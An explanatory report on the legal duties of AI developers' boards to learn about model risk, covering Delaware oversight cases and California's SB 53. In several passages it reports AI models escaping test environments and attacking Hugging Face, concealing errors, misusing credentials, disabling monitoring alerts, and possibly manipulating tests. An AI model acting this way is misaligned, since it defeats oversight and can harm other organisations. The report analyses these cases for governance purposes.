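# What directors of AI developers are legally obliged to know about model risk

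## What are directors for, and why is it hard for them to know about model risk?

Every company has a board of directors, a small group of people who hold final authority over the company and are legally accountable for how they use it. In the United States, under company law and securities law, directors can owe damages even over something they never found out. How much a director has to find out is an old question in businesses such as food and aviation, but a newer one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In those companies the product itself may be the most dangerous thing in the business, and the people who understand it best work well below board level.

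### The board and the managers

Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large US companies, requires a company's business to be managed by "or under the direction" of its board. The board of a large company can realistically only direct. It hires and fires the chief executive and other senior officers and oversees long-term strategy, while the officers run the company from day to day. Most directors have jobs elsewhere and meet a few times a year, so nearly everything they know about the business comes from the officers they are supposed to supervise.

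Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Without this protection, few sensible people would join a board. But it also puts a director who receives a reassuring report about an AI model, and honestly believes it, in a safer legal position than one who receives an alarming report and does nothing. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its law, still asks directors to read what management gives them critically, which is easier to do with accounts than with model evaluations.

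Few of these companies have their headquarters in Delaware. But under a long-standing rule of US law, a company's state of incorporation supplies the law governing relations between its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever it does business. Delaware's labour and environmental laws, by contrast, apply only within the state, as the State of Delaware explains in *About Delaware's General Corporation Law*. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*, Delaware companies made up over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70 percent of US stock market flotations in 2025. Companies incorporate in Delaware for its flexible statute, which lets them decide most of their internal arrangements, and for its Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose judges have written most of the modern US case law on companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware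 public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

### Care, loyalty and who pays

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of the important facts before making a business decision, and then to act prudently. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith.

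Much of the duty of loyalty concerns conflicts of interest, such as a director selling his own land to the company at an inflated price, but part of it concerns knowledge. A director may not have the company break the law to make a profit. By the state's own account, directors must also make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the regulatory laws that apply to it, and to monitor whether senior managers follow them. Failing to monitor can therefore be disloyal, but only if directors act in bad faith, which means knowingly failing to do their duty rather than doing it badly.

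The business judgment rule gives directors a lot of room in ordinary decisions. A court presumes that the board acted properly, and will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflicting interest took with due care and in good faith, even if it turned out to be unwise. Delaware's courts find a lapse of care only if directors were grossly negligent, which means they departed drastically from what a careful director would do. The theory is that shareholders want boards to take risks and would lose out if every failed gamble ended in court. A board that properly discussed a new model's dangers and then approved its release would have made the kind of decision that the rule protects.

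Most boards have further protection from a clause in the company's charter, its founding document, that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows this clause, but it cannot cover disloyalty, acts in bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. The clause can also protect officers, but not against claims made on the company's behalf. A chief executive could therefore owe the company damages for gross carelessness in cases where an outside director would not.

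When directors harm a company, the right to sue them belongs to the company, so claims here are usually brought on its behalf. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* (2025), a teaching text, compares this to a stolen lunch, where only the owner can sue the thief. The board normally decides which of the company's claims to pursue, and directors rarely want to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue in the company's place, with any damages going to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to bring the claim or convince a court that asking would be futile. Delaware's judges do not lightly excuse a shareholder from asking, because the suit takes a decision away from the board.

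The Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) shows how these rules combine. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to the company's shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it then paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. Without first asking the board, a pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors, arguing among other things that they had approved the plan without informing themselves fully. The fund lost. Facebook's charter contained the clause, so the directors faced no liability for carelessness, and the court saw no reason why they should lose the power to decide whether the company pursued that claim.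 The fund also failed to show that most of the board lacked independence from Zuckerberg.

If an AI developer's charter had such a clause, a shareholder who complained that the board had been careless about a dangerous model would face the same obstacle. To overcome it, the shareholder would have to allege something closer to bad faith.

### What model risk is

In this report, model risk means the chance that an AI model causes serious harm through what it can do or tends to do. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. Banks use the term more narrowly, for the danger that their calculations are wrong.

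A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause grave harm if someone used it or if the model escaped human control. One that Anthropic watches for is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. This ability is dangerous even if the model has no goals of its own, because a user could choose to misuse it.

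An alignment failure is a model acting against the intentions of its developer or user. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases from the training and testing of unreleased models. The models had concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. None of this takes extraordinary skill, and a model that hides small errors is worrying mostly because of what it might hide later. The attack on Hugging Face involved both extraordinary skill and an alignment failure, since the models were able to break in and did so where nobody had meant them to.

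Developers write safety frameworks, policies that set out how they test models for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic describes as voluntary. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, lists thresholds for weapons, for sabotage by misaligned models and for the automation of research, with the precautions planned for each. The policy is unusually explicit about who is told what, and when, so readers can trace how a test result is passed up through the company.

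### From the test to the boardroom

Suppose a research team at Anthropic finds that a model already in use inside the company hides its mistakes from the people who check its work.

The team may never get that far, because the test itself can mislead. Unlike bacteria in a food factory, a model might behave better when it is being inspected. In the policy, Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also foresees a point at which AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessments and could tamper with the evidence.

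If the team does get a true result, the company's specialists weigh it and write it into a draft Risk Report, a document on the dangers of Anthropic's models that the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. After they decide, the policy requires them to send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board's approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same dangers anyway.

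Anthropic's directors normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They may also learn of results late. A Risk Report can describe the position as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so a result that just missed one report could wait about seven months for another. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis sooner if it determines that a model in internal use poses misalignment risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public. It must then publish within 30 days, but that period starts only when someone makes the determination. The policy sets a minimum, so executives are free to tell directors earlier.

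Directors can also learn of a problem late because nobody in the company has noticed it. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models during an eleven-month lapse in which the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Better reporting to the board would not have helped until the company discovered the lapse.

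A result can also be softened before it reaches the board. Directors may read that a risk is "very low" when the evidence for that conclusion is strong or when it is weak. Anthropic used the phrase "very low risk" in February 2026 for the danger of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that also saw some of the non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its May summary, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so outside review can apparently strengthen a poorly supported report. But under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the directors do and then have 30 days to comment, so the board will often read the report without the outside review. The staff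 comments that accompany the report offer some protection against this.

A warning can also reach executives and go no further. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, and no new safeguards followed, according to a New York Times story that Business Standard published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives who have decided that a worry does not justify a delay have little reason to put it on the board's agenda.

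The channel through which directors learn about model risk may be in doubt. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In September the company began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. It updates the board on those reports every quarter, and promptly when it confirms one that involves a material safety risk. This gives staff a way around management, but only for breaches of the policy, so an alarming test result that breaks no rule still has to reach the board through management.

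That same month, however, OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that safety concerns can change a decision at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they reach the board, since executives can hold back a model on their own authority.

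### Three meanings of "obliged to know"

When lawyers say that directors are obliged to know about a risk, they may mean any of three duties. These duties come from different bodies of law, and a director can satisfy one while breaking another.

**A duty to have a reporting system.** Directors must try in good faith to set up some way for serious risks to be reported to them. Delaware's judges impose this as part of the duty of loyalty, and lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, stresses that because the duty is part of loyalty, a shareholder has to show bad faith, but the charter clause does not block the claim of a shareholder who can. The duty does not require directors to know any particular fact, so a board that built a decent system in good faith has met it even if the one result that mattered was never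 reported to them.

Directors have a duty to investigate before signing a registration statement, which a company files when it offers shares to the public and which includes the prospectus. This duty comes from a federal law, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933; Delaware's company statute does not deal with what companies must tell investors. If the registration statement is false or misleading on an important point, investors can sue the directors personally. An outside director's main defence is to prove that he or she made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the document was true. Directors can be liable for carelessness, even if they acted in good faith. The charter clause limiting directors' liability does not protect them here, because it covers only breaches of duties owed to the company and its shareholders under company law. However, the duty to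 investigate arises only when there is a registration statement.

Directors who know of warning signs and consciously do nothing also act in bad faith, and under Delaware law they are liable for breaching their duty of loyalty. This duty to act applies only when directors actually know of the warning signs. On its own, it would give boards a reason to hear as little as possible, which is largely why the law also requires a reporting system.

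The emails at OpenAI show how much these duties differ. If the warning never reached the directors, they had nothing to act on, but they could still be asked whether they had tried to set up a way for such warnings to reach them. If the company had been selling shares to the public at the time, using a prospectus that described its testing as well monitored, investors could have asked what each director did to check.

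## What must a board do to learn about serious risks?

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion, and did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" in the meantime. Allis-Chalmers, a maker of heavy electrical equipment, had pleaded guilty after some of its employees fixed prices with competitors, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to catch them. There was no evidence that any director had known about the price-fixing. Regulators had issued orders against the company over similar conduct in 1937, but the court did not count those as a warning.

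Under this rule, a director was safest knowing nothing. William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, moved away from it in the 1996 Caremark case. Caremark International, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides agreed to settle. Allen approved the settlement as fair, although the shareholders got very little, because he thought they would probably have lost. In explaining why, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them.

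Allen did not expect many shareholders to win on this basis. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" and thought only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show bad faith. The duty began as a comment in a case the shareholders were losing, and Delaware's highest court adopted it ten years later.

It did so in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against the directors of the bank AmSouth, which had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty and held that directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. As a result, the charter clause does not protect directors who fail at oversight in bad faith, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026). AmSouth's shareholders still lost, because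 the bank had a reporting system and its failure to catch these transactions did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

### What a shareholder must allege

Shareholders can make a Caremark claim in two ways. One is a reporting-system claim, in which they allege that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for learning of a serious risk. Directors who honestly tried to set one up have a good defense, even if the result was mediocre. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a suit against the aircraft maker's directors, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn explained that boards have wide discretion over the system's design. But they must try to put one in place, and it must report to the board.

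In a red-flag claim, shareholders allege that the directors knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously disregarded their duty to deal with it. The evidence usually comes from the company's own reporting system, though directors can also learn of it from a newspaper.

Both claims require bad faith. Directors rarely leave written evidence of it, so judges infer it from the circumstances. If a risk could destroy the company and the board did nothing to monitor it, a judge may conclude that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

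Most of the law comes from rulings on whether a suit can go ahead. A shareholder who has not first asked the board to sue must set out specific facts showing that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The Delaware Supreme Court held in the Facebook case that carelessness excused by the charter is not enough. The shareholder must find these facts without the usual power to demand evidence from the other side. In the second Boeing suit, Zurn limited the shareholders to company records they had obtained before suing, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

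Those records can still do a lot of damage to the directors' defense. In the first Boeing suit they ran to more than 630,000 pages, and Zurn was willing to infer that if they didn't contain something helpful to the directors, it did not exist. If a board discusses a danger but the minutes don't record it, it may look as if the discussion never happened. This is why the law firm MoFo, in *Red Flags Everywhere!*, advises boards to have their minutes show that directors asked questions and directed action.

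At this stage the judge assumes that the shareholder's specific allegations are true. The descriptions of the surviving suits below are therefore based on allegations, and a ruling for the shareholder means only that the suit continues.

### The ice cream maker

In early 2015, listeria bacteria contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, and three people died. According to Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*, Blue Bell recalled all of its products, closed all of its plants and laid off over a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private equity investment. The investment diluted the existing shareholders, and one of them, Jack Marchand, sued.

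VanHofwegen notes in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students, that managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that, according to Marchand, the reports never appeared in the board's minutes for that year. Managers gave the directors some good news about food safety, but not the important reports that would have given them a very different picture.

Marchand's complaint was mostly about what the board lacked. According to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, there was no food-safety committee, and the full board set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, even once or twice a year. The board neither required nor expected managers to deliver food-safety reports.

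The directors replied that Blue Bell followed federal and state food regulations and had sanitation manuals, that outsiders tested and audited its plants, and that managers reported to the board on the company's operations. The Court of Chancery agreed. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the court reasoned that Marchand was complaining that the company's monitoring had worked badly, whereas a reporting-system claim requires that no monitoring existed.

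In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. The company had manuals, tests and audits, but they all operated below the board. Food inspectors deal with the people who run a factory, and an inspection does not by itself inform the directors of the findings. Managers' reports on general operations were not enough either, because managers decided what went into them. The court concluded that the board had "made no effort" to set up its own way of monitoring the safety of the company's only product, as the law firm Jones Day reports in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

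The court called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell, largely because the company sold only ice cream. Courts have since used the phrase for risks so central to a business that the board itself must monitor them. A board can leave many lesser risks to managers. Blue Bell was privately held, so the ruling also showed that the duty does not depend on a stock market listing.

Jones Day described the facts as unusual and egregious, and in 2019 it was reasonable to see the case as an outlier.

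### The drug trial

Later that year the Court of Chancery let a suit go ahead against a board that had received plenty of reports. Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended heavily on an experimental treatment for lung cancer. The trial's rules counted a patient as responding only if a later scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. According to the complaint, managers counted unconfirmed responses too, which made the drug look much more effective than it was. The directors received reports showing this and did nothing while the company gave investors the inflated figures. When this became public, the shares lost about 70 percent of their value.

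Clovis had a reporting system, and the reports had reached the right people, so the shareholders succeeded with a red-flag claim. The drug trial's written rules helped them, because a director only needed to notice that managers were counting results that the rules excluded, not to judge whether the drug worked. When the warning is a breach of a clear rule, directors will find it hard to say that they did not recognise it.

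### The two crashes

Boeing redesigned its best-selling aircraft, the 737, to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus model. The new version, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that tended to tip its nose up, so engineers added software to push it back down. Pilots' manuals did not properly explain the software, which relied on one sensor of a type with a long record of failures. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing all 157.

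In the suit that followed, Zurn found Boeing's board "remarkably similar" to Blue Bell's. None of its five standing committees was assigned to oversee aircraft safety. Three people present when the board approved the 737 MAX in 2011 said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. From the aircraft's development until regulators grounded it, the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with it. Employees could report safety concerns to an internal review body, but it had no link to the board. The directors therefore never heard that a factory manager had warned in the summer of 2018 that he would hesitate to put his family on a Boeing plane.

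Boeing had more formal risk oversight than Blue Bell. Its audit committee oversaw an internal audit group and a yearly review of the company's main risks, and the directors argued that both covered safety. Zurn disagreed because, in practice, both focused on production and finance. A company with an elaborate risk management system can therefore still face a reporting-system claim over a risk that the system leaves out.

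The directors also argued that they had overseen safety by following the aircraft's progress through certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But they had followed it to find out when Boeing could start selling the plane. Like food inspections, certification was no substitute for a system of the board's own. It was also unreliable here because a Boeing pilot had misled the FAA about the software.

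The red-flag claim concerned the months between the crashes. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, in a half-page note that did not mention the software. The directors first met to discuss the crash on 23 November, on an optional call. By then the FAA had calculated that, without a correction, the software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own analysis supported this, but managers told the directors that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, the board decided to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

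The directors could learn of the Lion Air crash without a reporting system, and at least one had read and passed on news coverage that blamed the software. They believed Muilenburg's assurances instead, and Zurn ruled that by accepting these untested they had ignored a red flag. This limits the protection for directors who rely on managers' reports. Once there is credible public evidence that a product is killing people, directors can hardly rely on the word of the executive responsible for it.

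Zurn inferred that the directors had known they were falling short partly from an email that one of them, Arthur Collins, sent five days after the second crash. Collins proposed giving a whole board meeting to quality and safety, and recalled that another company had opened every board meeting with the subject. The email is weak evidence of what the directors knew before the crashes, and it would be unfortunate if suggesting improvements counted against a board. Zurn also had stronger evidence from a series of newspaper interviews with David Calhoun, then the board's lead director. Calhoun said that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Both claims were false, and he presumably made them because he knew what proper oversight would have involved.

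Some of the shareholders' claims failed, including their challenge to the decision to let Muilenburg keep share awards worth about $38.6 million when he left. Zurn treated that decision as a business judgment, since a quiet departure might have spared Boeing further harm. The rest of the case settled, with Boeing receiving $237.5 million and agreeing to reform how its board oversaw safety. The sum was one of the largest ever in a derivative suit, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers.

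### Officers, and boards that respond badly

In January 2023, Travis Laster, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, held in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors, usually within their own part of the business. The company's former head of human resources, for example, had to pass serious warnings about harassment upward. Boeing's executives had argued that Delaware law did not recognise Caremark claims against officers, and Zurn had left the question open. After Laster's ruling, an executive at an AI developer who suppresses a warning about a model could face such a claim.

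However, a claim against an officer belongs to the company, and shareholders can bring it only if the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. In the first Boeing suit, the shareholders did not explain why the directors could not judge a claim against the officers, so Zurn dismissed that part of the case. In the second, the shareholders failed to show that most of the directors were at risk of liability themselves, so the decision whether to sue stayed with the board.

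McDonald's directors were sued too, and that March Laster dismissed the case. The directors had known about the problem, which is often the hardest thing for a shareholder to show, but they had responded by hiring consultants, revising policies and introducing training. Laster wrote in the opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, that it is not enough to allege a "weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent" response. So directors who learn of a danger must respond in good faith, but a poor response alone does not make them liable.

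### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Four bolts were missing because Boeing's workers had removed them to repair faulty rivets in the fuselage, which was made by a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Nobody put the bolts back, recorded their removal or inspected the work.

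Public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 of Boeing's current and former directors and officers. The suit tested whether a company that has further failures after promising reforms should face stiffer liability. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) called this theory an opportunity for the court to expand directors' liability.

The case went to Zurn, who by then had joined the Delaware Supreme Court but returned to her old court to decide it. On 13 August 2026 she dismissed it. The two opinions, the second of which is *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), describe very different boards:

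| | Before the 2018 crash | Before the 2024 blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | One, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise; it met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | Not a regular topic | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports on safety | Occasional, when managers chose | Several regular series, with serious incidents due within 24 hours or as soon as practicable |
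| Employees' safety concerns | No route to the board | A confidential reporting programme, with regular updates to directors |
| First meeting after the accident | An optional call after 25 days | The safety committee met within a day |

Many of these arrangements came from the settlement of the first suit. They provided the evidence of good faith that defeated the second suit, rather than making Boeing's directors more vulnerable as repeat offenders.

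Marchand had found nothing about listeria in the minutes, but the pension funds found so much about manufacturing faults that they filled 95 pages of their complaint with it. They argued that the board had seen dozens of red flags. The directors' lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn largely agreed. If every troubling report could later support a lawsuit, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports.

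According to Zurn, a red flag must show directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, clearly enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern the kind of misconduct that caused the harm. Much of what the board had read did not meet these requirements. Reports of an inexperienced workforce described a business risk, and courts give directors more freedom over business risks than over breaches of law. Reports of debris left inside aircraft had no proven connection to the missing bolts.

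Two of the alleged red flags were harder to dismiss. The board had seen reports that employees were wrongly certifying production steps as complete. According to the 2023 report, the problem was at about the same level as in 2021, and the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But managers had looked for the causes, introduced training and simplified instructions, and Zurn viewed the problem as a continuing risk that they were working to address. On this reasoning, a board can know about a problem for years without it being fixed, as long as someone is making a genuine effort to fix it.

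The other concerned records of removed parts, which is very close to what went wrong with the door plug. The board's reports mentioned letters and notices from the FAA, and the pension funds said that some of these were about removal records. But the funds could not show that the directors had known this, so Zurn did not count the letters and notices as red flags. A more precise report would have helped the directors to prevent the accident but made it easier to sue them. Directors who deliberately kept reports vague would take a risk, because that would itself suggest bad faith, but managers can write vague reports without being asked.

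The funds also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared Boeing to Massey Energy, a coal company whose shareholders had alleged that its leaders knowingly broke mine-safety laws for profit. A board that knowingly breaks the law for profit acts disloyally, however good its reporting is. But Boeing's targets broke no law, and the company had repeatedly delayed production increases when problems arose.

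Much of the commentary on the ruling comes from law firms that advise boards. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who wrote *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, are partners at the firm that defended Boeing's directors. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the ruling narrows liability, which is probably too strong. The first Boeing board would also have lost under the 2026 reasoning, since it had no safety reporting of its own and disregarded a crash that killed 189 people. The second ruling does make clearer how hard it is to win a red-flag claim against a board that receives regular reports and has managers working on the problems.

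Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) uses the decision to advise boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, maintain a process for reporting problems upward and fixing them, and keep a record of directors engaging with what they hear. This advice is sensible, but it is about avoiding liability, and a company that followed all of it could still deliver a plane with missing bolts.

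### How often claims survive

*Duty of Oversight* reports that Delaware's courts seemed more open to oversight claims for several years before the second Boeing ruling. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) concludes that a shareholder must allege "fairly extreme facts" to survive a motion to dismiss. It adds that the ruling came as other states were urging companies to leave Delaware, saying its law is too hard on directors.

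Shareholders got past dismissal in three of the six rulings on directors described here, from *Stone* onward. Marchand, the Clovis shareholders and the first group of Boeing shareholders succeeded, while the shareholders of AmSouth and McDonald's and the second Boeing group failed. This tally is a poor guide to the odds in an ordinary case, because lawyers remember the surprising victories, and a proper survival rate would have to include the many suits that courts dismissed with little notice.

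Zurn's 2026 opinion describes some of those failures. Capital One's shareholders pointed to several years of regular reports to the bank's directors, and the judge saw at most "yellow flags of caution". Marriott's shareholders pointed to updates telling the board that Starwood, a hotel group Marriott had bought, needed better cybersecurity, and those were not red flags either. In both cases the directors had been hearing about the problem, which made it harder to portray them as disloyal.

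### What the duty demands

Directors should do more than the minimum needed to avoid liability. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reproduces a Delaware judgment that distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes how directors ought to behave, from the more lenient test a court applies when someone sues them. Careful directors inform themselves properly, and the Caremark cases show how far short of that directors can fall before they have to pay the company damages.

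At a minimum, directors must make a sincere effort to learn about the risks that could ruin the company. For a mission-critical risk, they need a reporting system that regularly brings the board both good and bad news, without leaving managers to decide whether the subject comes up. Blue Bell and Boeing show that neither a regulator's approval nor a general risk committee that never discusses the risk can replace such a system. When a clear warning arrives, directors must respond in good faith, which in a serious case includes questioning managers who say that all is well.

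The duty does not require directors to succeed. The law firm Wachtell Lipton writes in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors need not be omniscient or infallible. They do not have to be experts either. Boeing promised in its settlement to have at least three directors who knew about aviation, engineering or product safety, but that promise bound only Boeing. Directors elsewhere can rely on people who understand the product, as long as the board hears from those people.

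The duty also does not set a level of safety. In each of these cases, the court asked whether the directors had tried to find out about the risk and what they did when they knew. It did not decide how much listeria was too much or how reliable a sensor should be. In the first Boeing case, Zurn acknowledged that it might seem callous to discuss shareholders' losses after two crashes. The primary victims were the dead and their families, but the suit before her was about the billions of dollars the crashes had cost the company, and the settlement money went to Boeing.

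## Which AI safety laws require that directors be told something?

Of the AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union, only California's expressly requires companies to give directors particular information, and that requirement covers only complaints that staff make through one internal channel. An EU code of practice calls for oversight by the board or a similar body, but signing it is voluntary. Most of the reporting that these laws require goes to governments and the public. The Caremark duty lets each board design its own reporting system, so two boards acting in good faith can receive very different information about the same danger. A statute could reduce that variation by listing what a company must tell its directors.

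### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

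A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages the danger from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

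One of the ten topics is internal governance, meaning the practices that make sure the company carries out the rest. SB 53 does not require those practices to involve the board. But a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, so if it promised in the framework to give directors the test results before each release, the state could enforce that promise. A company could avoid this duty by leaving the promise out. Breaking a promise made in another document, such as Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, would not in itself violate SB 53 unless the company had made that document part of the framework the law requires.

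The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
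- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The first of these is a dangerous capability and the last is an alignment failure, while an unsupervised cyberattack could involve either or both. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. A model could therefore wipe out much of its developer's market value, which is what shareholders would sue over, without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

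Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

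These definitions did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report. There is no sign that it injured anyone or did damage close to the required scale. The remaining ground for a report is deception, but a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone.

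A later case looks closer to requiring a report. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But OpenAI would have had to report this to the state only if the agents had used deception and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both conditions are matters of judgment, and the developer is the first to judge them.

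OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months. The law does not require the developer to show its directors that summary. A sensible company would do so anyway, but a state official could lawfully know more than the directors about the company's most dangerous unreleased model.

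According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. The audits might have given directors a source of information that managers did not control.

### False statements and penalties

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

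This is stricter than the Caremark duty, under which honest but careless directors are not liable. A developer can break SB 53 by telling the public, without checking, that its testing is well monitored, even if it believes the claim. The rule gives companies a reason to have somebody senior verify such claims before publishing them, but that person need not be a director, and any penalty falls on the company.

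A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest of the large developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

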